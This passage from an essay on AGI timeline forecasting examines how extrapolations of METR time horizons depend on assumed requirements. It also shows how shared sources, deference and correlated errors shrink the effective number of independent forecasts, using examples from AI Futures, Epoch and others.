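Many arguments from time horizons have two parts. One is how fast the horizon grows. The other is how long it has to be before the event happens. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, the top of the range METR considers reliable, and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a required length of $H$ hours after

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{16}\right) \text{ months}$$

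A work-month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Requirement: one work-month | Requirement: one work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

Suppose one forecaster assumes a four-month doubling time and thinks a work-month horizon is enough, while another assumes a seven-month doubling time and requires a work-year. Their dates are 35 months apart. After enough new models, they should agree on the doubling time. Their dates will then be 14 months apart if it turns out to be four months, or 25 months apart if it is seven. They could predict every future horizon identically and still disagree about the date, because they can't tell from the horizon data whether a work-month is enough.

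The gap between their dates is 3.6 doublings multiplied by the time each doubling takes, so fast progress brings the dates closer together even though neither forecaster has changed their mind about the requirement. Someone who saw only the two dates might think the forecasters had been persuading each other.

Even the trend may be hard to settle, because the doubling time could change. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the second would take 3.6 months. That 12-day difference would be very hard to detect, but seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the parameter for this kind of acceleration could by itself move the Automated Coder forecast from 2028 to 2049. The note's author thinks the model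 is far too sensitive to this parameter.

The long horizons are also extrapolations. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original horizon figures mostly took people eight hours or less. To measure a work-year horizon directly, METR would need tasks that take a person about a year.

### Evidence about the requirement

In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing new horizon data. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the second change to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model. That threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, which is about six months at his new rate, or less if he expects doublings to speed up.

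The cut may well have been reasonable, because if an AI model with a horizon of hours is already more useful than expected, a one-year horizon may be enough. But another forecaster could use the same AI model, be just as impressed, and still think the requirement is three years. The update lists no similar cut for Lifland, who works with the same model of AI progress and the same horizon data.

The requirement also depends on which tasks the horizon covers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on one class of software tasks than on METR's. The author had expected a factor of about four. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so by that estimate, models with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks are already past a work-month on these. Whether that satisfies a forecaster's requirement depends on how much of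 AI research consists of such tasks.

Similarly, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies a crucial difference between Lifland's and Erdil's timelines as how far they think benchmark gains indicate progress towards AGI. Someone can have a long timeline and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. Epoch analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over 2025. Those who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, so the year's results gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's timeline.

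Revenue may be a better measure of usefulness. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, compared with the survey's median forecast of $16 billion. Epoch's analysis suggests that AI may be becoming useful faster than people with either short or long timelines predict. This counts against the view that benchmark gains are mostly empty. But it doesn't show how much revenue an AI would earn just before it could do every job, so forecasters can still disagree about that threshold.

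Erdil's own timeline has apparently shortened a lot. An earlier Patel interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu opens with a part titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, while his Epoch colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about how to interpret AI being much better at some things than others. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, 14 years away. Full automation and economic transformation may not be quite the same event, but it seems likely that evidence has closed part of the gap.

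### What evidence can settle before the event

Forecasters should be able to settle how fast the horizon has been growing and, with more effort, how much current AI speeds up people using it for real work (uplift). In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue to its methods for forecasting coding automation. Data like this can change what people think is required, as Opus 4.6 did for Kokotajlo, but it leaves a lot to judgement.

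The most direct way to test a requirement is to reach it. If the horizon passes a work-month and the event doesn't happen, a work-month wasn't enough. Such a test can only rule out requirements that are too low. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that a work-month is enough, 30% that it takes a work-year and 20% that it takes a work-decade, and a second gives the same possibilities 10%, 30% and 60%. If a work-month turns out not to be enough, the first forecaster's probability for a work-decade rises to 40% and the second's to 67%. The gap between them falls from 40 percentage points to 27, and more measurements on the way to a work-year won't reduce it further.

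The view that AGI needs only a short time horizon can be proved wrong years before AGI arrives, if AI reaches that horizon and AGI doesn't follow. The view that AGI needs a work-decade can't be tested until either AGI arrives before the horizon reaches a work-decade or the horizon gets there, which would take almost three and a half years if it doubled every four months.

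## Finding the sources that forecasts share

Many of these tests are years away. For now, people have to judge an agreement between forecasts by how the forecasters reached it. Checking this takes some work, but the steps are simple:

1. For each forecast, list the data, the model or argument that turns the data into a date, the assumptions, and the people the forecaster consulted.
2. If an item on the list is itself somebody's forecast or estimate, list what went into that too. Stop at something that somebody measured, or at a judgement with no stated basis.
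3. Mark every item that appears under more than one forecast.
4. For each marked item, ask how far each forecast would move if the item were wrong.

Forecasts that are listed separately can rely on the same model. Epoch AI's review of the timelines available in late 2022 covers ten forecasts, five from explicit models and five from judgement. One of the models is Ajeya Cotra's, which estimates the computing power AI will need by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. One of the judgement-based forecasts is Cotra's later update, which she derived from the same model. Another is by Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models in the review. Treating the ten forecasts as independent would count Cotra's model at least twice, and probably three times.

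Step 4 matters because forecasters may cite a source but hardly use it. Asking how a hypothetical result would change their forecasts can show whether they rely on it. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) would speed up threefold. Both groups gave higher estimates, with medians of 20.5% and 18%, when they assumed AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating humans at the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, because many of them already expected that by 2027. An error in a month-long evaluation would therefore mislead both groups much more than an error in RE-Bench would.

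### Three kinds of dependence

If two doctors give a patient the same diagnosis, they may have looked at the same test results, one may have told the other, or they may have had the same training. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) call these shared evidence, direct dependence and shared backgrounds. All three can make reports agree, so you can't tell from a correlation between two doctors' past diagnoses which one caused it.

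When two AI forecasters have always given similar dates, the way their forecasts change can show why they agree. If they share evidence, such as METR's time horizons, a correction to the data will change both forecasts, even if the forecasters have never met. If one has been following the other, the follower's forecast will change whenever the leader's does, whatever the reason. If they share a background, they may use different data and never speak, but both assume, say, that exponential trends usually continue. Correcting one dataset would then change only one forecast, and talking to each other probably wouldn't expose the assumption, because neither would think to question it.

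Pilditch and colleagues work through an example of shared evidence. You think a storm tomorrow is 50% likely. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and your friends Alex and Jessie pass them on imperfectly (the published figures imply 80% accuracy). Alex says there will be a storm, which raises the chance to 68%. Then Jessie says so too, which raises it to 82% if they heard different weather reports, but only to 76% if they heard the same one.

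Jessie's word is still some evidence in the second case, because it makes it less likely that Alex misheard. But even if a hundred more friends passed on the same weather report, the chance would never exceed 80%, because that is how often the report is right. If each friend relied on a different report, the chance would approach 100%.

Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to notice how much shared evidence makes reports redundant. People seem to be better at accounting for shared backgrounds.

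### When the sources talk to each other

The storm figures come from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show what directly influences what. Each item has a table of its probabilities given the items with arrows pointing to it. Pilditch and colleagues consider Bayesian networks the best available method for studying dependence, but argue that they fail once the sources talk to each other.

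In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, Alex and Jessie both speak to Danny, and you hear only Danny, who says there will be a storm. To add Danny to the network, you need a table of how likely he is to say "storm" after each combination of his friends' reports. Suppose he says it 70% of the time if both friends did, 50% if they disagreed and 30% if neither did. Danny's report then raises the chance of a storm to about 57% whether or not his friends heard the same weather report, so a shared source no longer lowers the estimate.

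The exact match is partly a coincidence of how the table is set up. If Danny said "storm" only when both friends had, the network would give 82% and 76% again. But to use the network, you would still have to know how Danny combines what he hears, including whether he checks if his friends have the same source. The network takes this behaviour as an input and can't be used to work out what he ought to conclude.

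AI forecasters sometimes defer to one another. In August 2026, Kokotajlo needed to estimate how fast coding uplift (the speed-up that AI gives programmers) was growing. Survey data from Anthropic suggested that it was doubling about every 3.5 months. According to the AI Futures Project, he chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought growth was slower. Greenblatt's own forecast, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), used METR's time horizons. To weigh Kokotajlo's 5 months correctly beside Lifland's and Greenblatt's views, an outsider would have to know how much he deferred and whether those two had already influenced each other.

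Bayesian networks of this kind also can't contain loops, but co-authors like Kokotajlo and Lifland influence each other. And outsiders rarely know who has talked to whom. The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 tabletop exercises simulating the arrival of AGI, which its authors say informed their thinking. The project lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the participants, but outsiders can't tell who influenced whom.

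No general solution exists, so Pilditch and colleagues suggest passing on more detail. If three neighbours each tell you that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10pm, you know there was one sighting, whereas if each says only that someone saw a bear, it sounds like three. Forecasters who name their dataset, its version and the people they consulted similarly help anyone combining forecasts to spot shared sources.

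### What the reports cannot reveal

Without such details, no amount of skill in comparing forecasts will fill the gap. Bara's theorem, mentioned earlier, can be seen in a small example. Two reports both answer yes to a question on which yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and each report is right 70% of the time. If the second is a copy of the first, the chance of yes is 70%. If they are independent, it is

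$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84.5\%$$

Someone who sees only the two reports has to give the same answer in both situations. Even the best compromise, about 77%, is wrong by seven percentage points in either situation. Knowing exactly how reliable each report is doesn't help, since the example already assumes that knowledge.

In an experiment that Bara published as a preprint in August 2026, a small language model had to work out fictional companies' quarterly revenue from short, invented memos. Each memo gave three figures for the calculation, and the memos were slightly wrong about the true revenue. Going from 1 to 32 reports on one memo cut the share of 95% ranges that contained the truth from 94.0% to 26.3%, because the extra reports narrowed the ranges without removing the memo's error.

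Bara then fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 reports relied on one memo, the ranges contained the truth 40% of the time. With 16 memos, they contained it 92.7% of the time. The ranges therefore missed more often because the reports shared a memo, not because there were many reports.

Accounting for which reports shared a memo fixed most of the problem, but coverage still fell as low as 85%. The model tended to repeat its mistakes, and its errors on two readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. This resembles the effect of a shared background among forecasters, which a list of sources would not reveal. Coverage returned to 94–95% once Bara allowed for the repeated mistakes, although he tried this only after seeing the simpler method fall short.

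He also tested whether a program could detect shared memos from the wording of the reports. The program sorted sets of four reports into groups that seemed to have a common source. Rewriting the explanations in a more varied style added 1.4 groups on average, while replacing one shared memo with four added 0.04. The program was responding to style and barely to the number of memos behind the reports.

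These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to human forecasters, because they come from one small model, one kind of synthetic document and a deliberately artificial rewriting of the explanations. The theorem doesn't depend on the model, the documents or the rewriting.

### What went into the forecasts of 2026

Some of the 2026 forecasters have published their inputs. In the table below, "stated" means the forecasters name the input themselves. "Inferred" means their circumstances suggest they used it, such as a job at an AI company or a question in the same survey. A dash means neither applies, though they may still have used the input.

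| Forecast | METR's time horizons | Capability indices | Compute | Revenue | Earlier surveys | Private company knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, early 2026 | Stated | – | Stated | Stated | – | Stated (talks with company researchers) |
| AI Futures Project, Aug 2026 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated (Anthropic staff) | Stated (same surveys) |
| AI Futures authors, Nov 2026 | Inferred (from August) | Inferred (from August) | Inferred (from August) | Inferred (from August) | Inferred (from August) | Stated (METR's report on Anthropic) |
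| Redwood Research, 2025 | Stated | – | – | – | – | – |
| LEAP panel, Apr–May 2026 | Inferred | – | – | – | – | Inferred (some panellists) |
| AI Impacts' researchers, Dec 2024 | Not possible | – | – | – | – | Inferred (some respondents) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hassabis, Christiano and Erdil, Oct–Nov 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Inferred |

Private company knowledge appears in the most rows, but it comes from people at several companies, so the most common single source is METR's horizons. LEAP's link to them is indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for AGI dates and METR horizons in the same survey, so panellists at least had the measure in mind, but it is unclear how much it affected their AGI dates. The institute also collects panellists' written reasons, which could be checked for this. Metaculus publishes an aggregate without a list of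 inputs, and by July its forecasters could read several of the other forecasts in the table, so its blank row is not evidence of independence.

The table also doesn't show that several of its columns share a source, Anthropic. The company's rapid revenue growth was one reason the AI Futures authors shifted their forecasts in early 2026. They used surveys of Anthropic's staff in their August forecasts and METR's report on Anthropic in their November ones. If Anthropic has had an unusually good run, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, the resulting error could enter through several columns at once.

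In August, the AI Futures Project forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same answer "independently", which made him slightly more confident. The methods start from different measurements, but the project uses each to set the same unknown in the same model, the effective compute that an Automated Coder would need. The rest of the model then calculates when companies will reach that level, so errors in its forecasts of compute or algorithmic progress would affect all three dates.

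The measurements overlap too. The revenue method fits revenue to Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The uplift method also uses a capability index, to correct for one Anthropic model being ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift comes from another METR study. The same three people also chose the parameters for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit their existing views may have subconsciously influenced them. Lifland had seen the output of a simpler uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

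Kokotajlo notes that a fourth method fits as well. The project compares events with the predictions in *AI 2027* and estimates that reality is moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace. The scenario runs from early 2025 to an Automated Coder in 2027, so the date becomes

$$2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{0.75} \approx 2027.6$$

or mid-2027. The 75% is new evidence about the pace of progress, but the 2027 isn't new. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's own median when they started writing. The fourth method is therefore partly Kokotajlo's old forecast, stretched to match events, and it would be a mistake to count it as separate confirmation of his new one.

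People can also use other forecasts as reference points for their own. A commenter on the early 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After going through their numbers more carefully, they found they were close to Lifland on both main milestones. Recording the first answer would have added a third forecast based mostly on the other two.

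### One error in several forecasts

An error in a shared source can spread to the forecasts that use it, as one that METR fixed on 3 March 2026 shows. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the method for fitting the curves used to estimate models' time horizons had penalised steep curves. This made every curve slightly too flat and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

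Anyone extrapolating from those values had started too far along the trend. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut delays every later milestone by

$$4 \times \log_2\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right) \approx 1.3 \text{ months}$$

The delay can be longer if the forecaster also recalculates the trend, because the fix changed older models' values less. Suppose the horizon had seemed to double every four months for two years. If the fix leaves the first value unchanged and lowers the last by 20%, the doubling time becomes 4.2 months. A milestone seven doublings away would come about three months later.

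For everyone who uses the 50% horizons this way, the fix moves the dates in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have reduced the error at all. The shift of a few months is still trivial compared with the decades that separate some forecasts. The effect on forecasts that use 80% horizons is less clear. The fix generally raised those horizons, but it raised them more for older models, which makes growth look slower. AI Futures uses an 80% horizon in its requirement for an Automated Coder, and its early 2026 update doesn't mention the correction.

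Forecasts that use METR's data also share larger uncertainties. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR thinks correcting errors in task lengths could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. At a four-month doubling time, a 30% cut equals two months of growth, and a 60% cut more than five. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because of a handful of RE-Bench tasks.

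*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 task samples covered one to four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 fell. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people from its own circles. One of the original research's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

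None of these faults on its own would move a date by more than a few months. Dates could move by years, however, if the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. That would affect every forecast with "stated" in the first column of the table. METR itself calls human task time a very imperfect proxy.

### What would count as a separate source

A source is separate from METR's horizons if the two would be wrong for different reasons. The AI researchers' answers from December 2024 pass this test most easily, because METR didn't publish its first horizons until March 2025. But the respondents had all published at the same few venues, so they may share a background with each other and with METR's staff.

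Some older models would also be unaffected by a mistake in METR's task lengths. Epoch's review includes one by Tom Davidson that uses no measurements of what AI can do, and so leaves out a great deal of evidence. It treats AI research so far as a series of failed attempts, counted in years, researcher-hours or computing power, and estimates the chance that one of the next few attempts will succeed. Davidson's model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2044, with a median after 2100.

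New measurements could also help. If another group wrote its own tasks and timed its own experts, its results would be separate from METR's data, but they would still depend on human time being a good measure of difficulty. A trial that timed engineers on their ordinary work with and without AI would depend on neither METR's data nor that assumption.

It is harder to tell whether forecasts based on revenue are independent of those based on METR's horizons. Customers' payments don't depend on METR's tasks, so the two can't share a measurement error. But AI companies have spent rapidly growing sums on computing power, which probably raised both horizons and revenue. If that spending stops growing, forecasts that extrapolate either trend will give dates that are too early, for the same reason. Bara points out that two reports with no recorded source in common can still have a hidden common cause.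 Tracing sources therefore can't prove that forecasts are independent, though it can show that they are dependent.

Company leaders might be separate sources. Hassabis and Amodei run different companies and see different unreleased systems. If each relied mainly on his own company's results, their agreement would be corroboration, at least about whatever event they both had in mind. But they may just as well be describing the same public trends, and outsiders can't tell which because the interviews give only the dates.

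## Estimating how many independent forecasts there are

Tracing the inputs of ten forecasts can show that they share sources, but not how much information they provide together. The usual measure of this is their effective number, which is the number of independent forecasts that would provide as much information.

### The formula and its ceiling

Suppose $n$ forecasters each name a year for the same event. Each forecaster's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ years, called the standard error. Any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging the forecasts also averages the errors, so the variance of the average's error is

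$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2 \times \frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

In the brackets, the first term comes from the $n$ errors themselves and the second from the $n(n-1)$ ways of pairing one forecaster with another. For $k$ independent forecasts, the second term is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number:

$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

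Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Ten forecasts with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. If each has a standard error of 8 years, their average has a standard error of 5.9 years, compared with 2.5 years if the ten were independent.

As $n$ grows, $k$ approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it, because averaging can't cancel the error that the forecasts share. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

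| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Even a weak correlation between forecasters' errors greatly reduces the number of independent forecasts in a large sample. If the correlation within each group were 0.1, AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents would count as 9.9 independent forecasters and LEAP's 264 panellists as 9.7, even though the first group is six times as large.

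Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. In the table, the effective number of forecasts changes most when ρ is low. For ten forecasts, raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 nearly halves the effective number, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 hardly changes it. Someone confident that ρ is above 0.5 therefore doesn't need to know it precisely.

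The formula assumes that every pair of forecasters has the same correlation, but real forecasts come in clusters. Suppose six of eight forecasts use the same dataset and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, while the other two are independent of all the others. A plain average of all eight is worth only 2.0 independent forecasts, because the cluster gets three quarters of the weight. Averaging the six first, then averaging that result with the other two, gives a forecast worth 3.2 independent forecasts.

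### Correlating past errors

The most direct way to estimate ρ is to correlate the forecasters' errors on resolved questions that they all answered. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites correlations between experts of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly page sales, the average correlation was 0.60. These numbers shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because the paper is about correlations between experts' estimates rather than their errors, and the estimates of any two accurate experts will be highly correlated.

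Their mathematical model does show why using different data may not help much. If two experts each rely on a single, different indicator, their estimates are as correlated as the indicators are, apart from any noise in the experts' judgement. If one AI forecaster used only time horizons and another used only revenue, their dates would still be correlated if horizons and revenue are.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured errors directly by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. He defined the error as the model's probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs, for an average of 0.77.

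Some of the models may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation was 0.78 without them. At 0.77, three models are worth

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.18$$

independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is the ceiling for an unlimited number of such models.

He concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation doesn't establish this, because both models in a pair have the same outcome subtracted from their probabilities. Imagine that two people in separate rooms pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around 50%, on questions that are really coin flips. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's guesses have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

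$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86$$

This is higher than for the language models, even though the two people have only the questions in common. Spiro's 0.77 is a fair guide to how little averaging the three models would reduce their squared error. But we can't tell from it how much of the shared error comes from similar training and how much from events nobody could have predicted.

That distinction may not matter to someone planning around AGI. If an unforeseeable war or discovery moves AGI by ten years, every forecaster's error shifts by the same amount, and consulting more forecasters won't remove that shift.

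Forecasters can also share an error that doesn't show up in the correlation, which only measures how errors vary around each forecaster's own average. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their average forecast would still be about 11 points too high, but this shared bias doesn't affect the correlation. Likewise, the errors of AI forecasters who were all five years too late on average could have a correlation of zero.

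In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 fairly small models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. This makes the task more like naming a date. They measured the errors in powers of ten. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them count as about 1.1 independent answers. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of those count as about 1.65. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%.

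The same experiment shows why one question isn't enough to reveal the dependence. On any single question, a model's answers scattered around their own centre as if they were independent. The high correlation appeared only across questions, because the centre was wrong by a different amount on each. AGI timelines are all answers to roughly the same question, so they could also look independent while scattering around a date that is wrong by decades.

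Human-built forecasting models have similar problems. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, a 2025 paper on epidemic forecasting, finds that the combined COVID-19 forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had 34% less error than a baseline, and that the reduction would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased with uncorrelated errors. One cluster of 14 models had an average correlation of 0.86, so by the formula they count as 1.15 independent models.

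AI forecasters don't have hundreds of resolved questions in common. If two of them have ten, and their errors on those ten have a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.86 count as about 1.1 independent forecasts, and ten with a correlation of zero count as ten, so the measurement tells us very little about how many independent forecasts there are. Most of the available questions are also short-range ones about AI benchmarks, and shared errors on those may have little to do with shared errors about AGI.

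### Comparing the scatter with the stated uncertainty

It is also possible to estimate ρ without any resolved questions. Each forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a part of their own, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Taking the difference between two forecasts removes the shared part. The scatter of the forecasts around their average therefore reflects only the forecasters' own errors, and its expected variance is

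$$D = (1-\rho)\sigma^2$$

Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, derived this relation for analysts forecasting a company's earnings. If the forecasters are equally accurate and calibrated, their stated uncertainty gives $\sigma$, and

$$\rho \approx 1 - \frac{D}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose ten forecasters' median dates have a standard deviation of 4 years, but each forecaster states an uncertainty of 8 years. Then ρ is about 1 − 16/64 = 0.75. The ten count as 1.3 independent forecasts, and their average has a standard error of 7.0 years. Someone who looked only at the scatter might divide 4 by the square root of 10 and conclude that the standard error was only 1.3 years. The closer together the dates were, the more overconfident that person would be.

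Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, show that overall uncertainty in economic forecasts equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks that affect everyone. How well disagreement measures uncertainty therefore depends on how stable the environment is and how far ahead people are forecasting. AGI timelines seem to involve an unstable environment and a long horizon, so disagreement is probably a poor measure of their uncertainty.

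The three AI Futures forecasts from August for the Automated Coder include the medians and ranges needed to estimate ρ. The windows are too lopsided to use directly, but taking the logarithm of the time remaining makes them more symmetrical. On that scale, the medians have a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the typical stated uncertainty is about 1.4. This gives a ρ of roughly 0.86, which would make the three forecasts equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. That is plausible for three colleagues using the same model, but three medians are far too few for a reliable estimate. The calculation also assumes equal uncertainty, and Kokotajlo's window is much narrower than the other two.

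A more serious problem is that the method depends on people stating their uncertainty accurately. Murphy and colleagues report roughly equal figures for LEAP experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement among them, which would make ρ about zero. The average of 200 experts' forecasts would then be 14 times as accurate as a single expert's, which is hard to believe.

The experts' ranges are more likely to be too narrow. If forecasters who stated errors of 8 years really had errors of 16, the same scatter of 4 years would imply a ρ of 0.94 instead of 0.75. So overconfidence makes forecasters look more independent than they are. Different definitions of AGI have the same effect, because they spread the dates out without adding information.

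Barron and colleagues avoid relying on stated uncertainty by using how far the average forecast missed. If $S$ is the expected squared error of the average, then

$$\rho = \frac{S - D/n}{(1 - 1/n)D + S}$$

For ten forecasters with a scatter of 4 years and an average that typically misses by 7, this again gives about 0.75. The typical miss is hard to estimate for AGI, however, because its first arrival will provide only one miss, whereas a company reports earnings repeatedly and a researcher can average over many. This version also assumes that any information two forecasters share is shared by all of them, so it can't represent clusters like the six forecasts that used one dataset.

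### Watching forecasts move together

Forecasters' revisions give some evidence of how dependent their forecasts are. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how the median dates of 15 forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Hassabis, Erdil, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, changed from 2023 to April 2026. It applies one approximate definition of AGI to all of them, which is that most purely cognitive labour can be automated with better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. Every charted forecaster who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

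These forecasters had changed their timelines together before. Most shortened them between 2023 and 2025, though some, such as Besiroglu, did not. During 2025 several moved their forecasts later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Two shared shifts among so many people suggest a common influence.

Revisions are useful because they don't change the true date. If a forecaster moves four years earlier, their error changes by four years, even though nobody knows what the error is. People who revise together therefore have errors that change together, but this doesn't show whether the errors are getting larger or smaller. For example, two forecasters might move from 2036 and 2040 to 2032 and 2036. If AGI arrives in 2032, their forecasts went from four and eight years too late to exactly right and four years too late. If it arrives in 2045, they went from nine and five years too early to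 13 and nine years too early.

The chart also doesn't show whether forecasters were responding to the same news or copying each other. FutureSearch associates the 2026 revisions with rapid progress at Anthropic, and people following that progress could have moved their dates earlier without looking at each other's forecasts. The chart could look the same if a few well-known forecasters had reacted to the news and the others had copied them. The order of the revisions might help separate these explanations, but the chart rounds the forecasts to four points in time.

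That rounding leaves at most three revisions per forecaster, too few to calculate a useful correlation. Selection may also exaggerate the agreement, because "everyone who updated" leaves out anyone who saw the same news and found no reason to publish a new date. FutureSearch also acknowledges that its common definition only loosely fits what some people on the chart were forecasting, so a change in someone's date could partly reflect a change in the event they were forecasting.

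None of these methods can produce a precise ρ for AGI timelines. ρ is probably high, at least among forecasters who follow AI closely, because they see the same public trends and have to allow for the same unpredictable events. If ρ is between 0.5 and 0.9, the average of ten forecasts with standard errors of 8 years has a standard error of 5.9 to 7.6 years. The ten then count as only one or two independent forecasts, and a better estimate of ρ within that range would change this count very little.

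### When some forecasters are better than others

The formula for the effective number also assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate. If one has a standard error of 6 years and another has 10, the best weighted average gives the first a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

and the second the rest. With independent errors, the better forecaster gets 74% of the weight and the combined standard error is 5.1 years, so the weaker forecaster still helps. At a correlation of 0.6, the better forecaster gets all the weight. Using equal weights at that point would give a standard error of 7.2 years, which is worse than listening to the better forecaster alone.

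The weaker forecaster adds nothing when ρ equals the ratio of the two standard errors, here 6/10. Above that, the formula gives them a negative weight, which moves the combined estimate away from their date. This could work if someone knew ρ precisely, but it would be reckless with only a rough guess.

When forecasts are combined, a weaker forecaster with unusual errors can be more useful than a stronger one whose errors resemble everyone else's. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of forecasts from five language models on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each combination had five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and they scored all 101 possible combinations. The best one used two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

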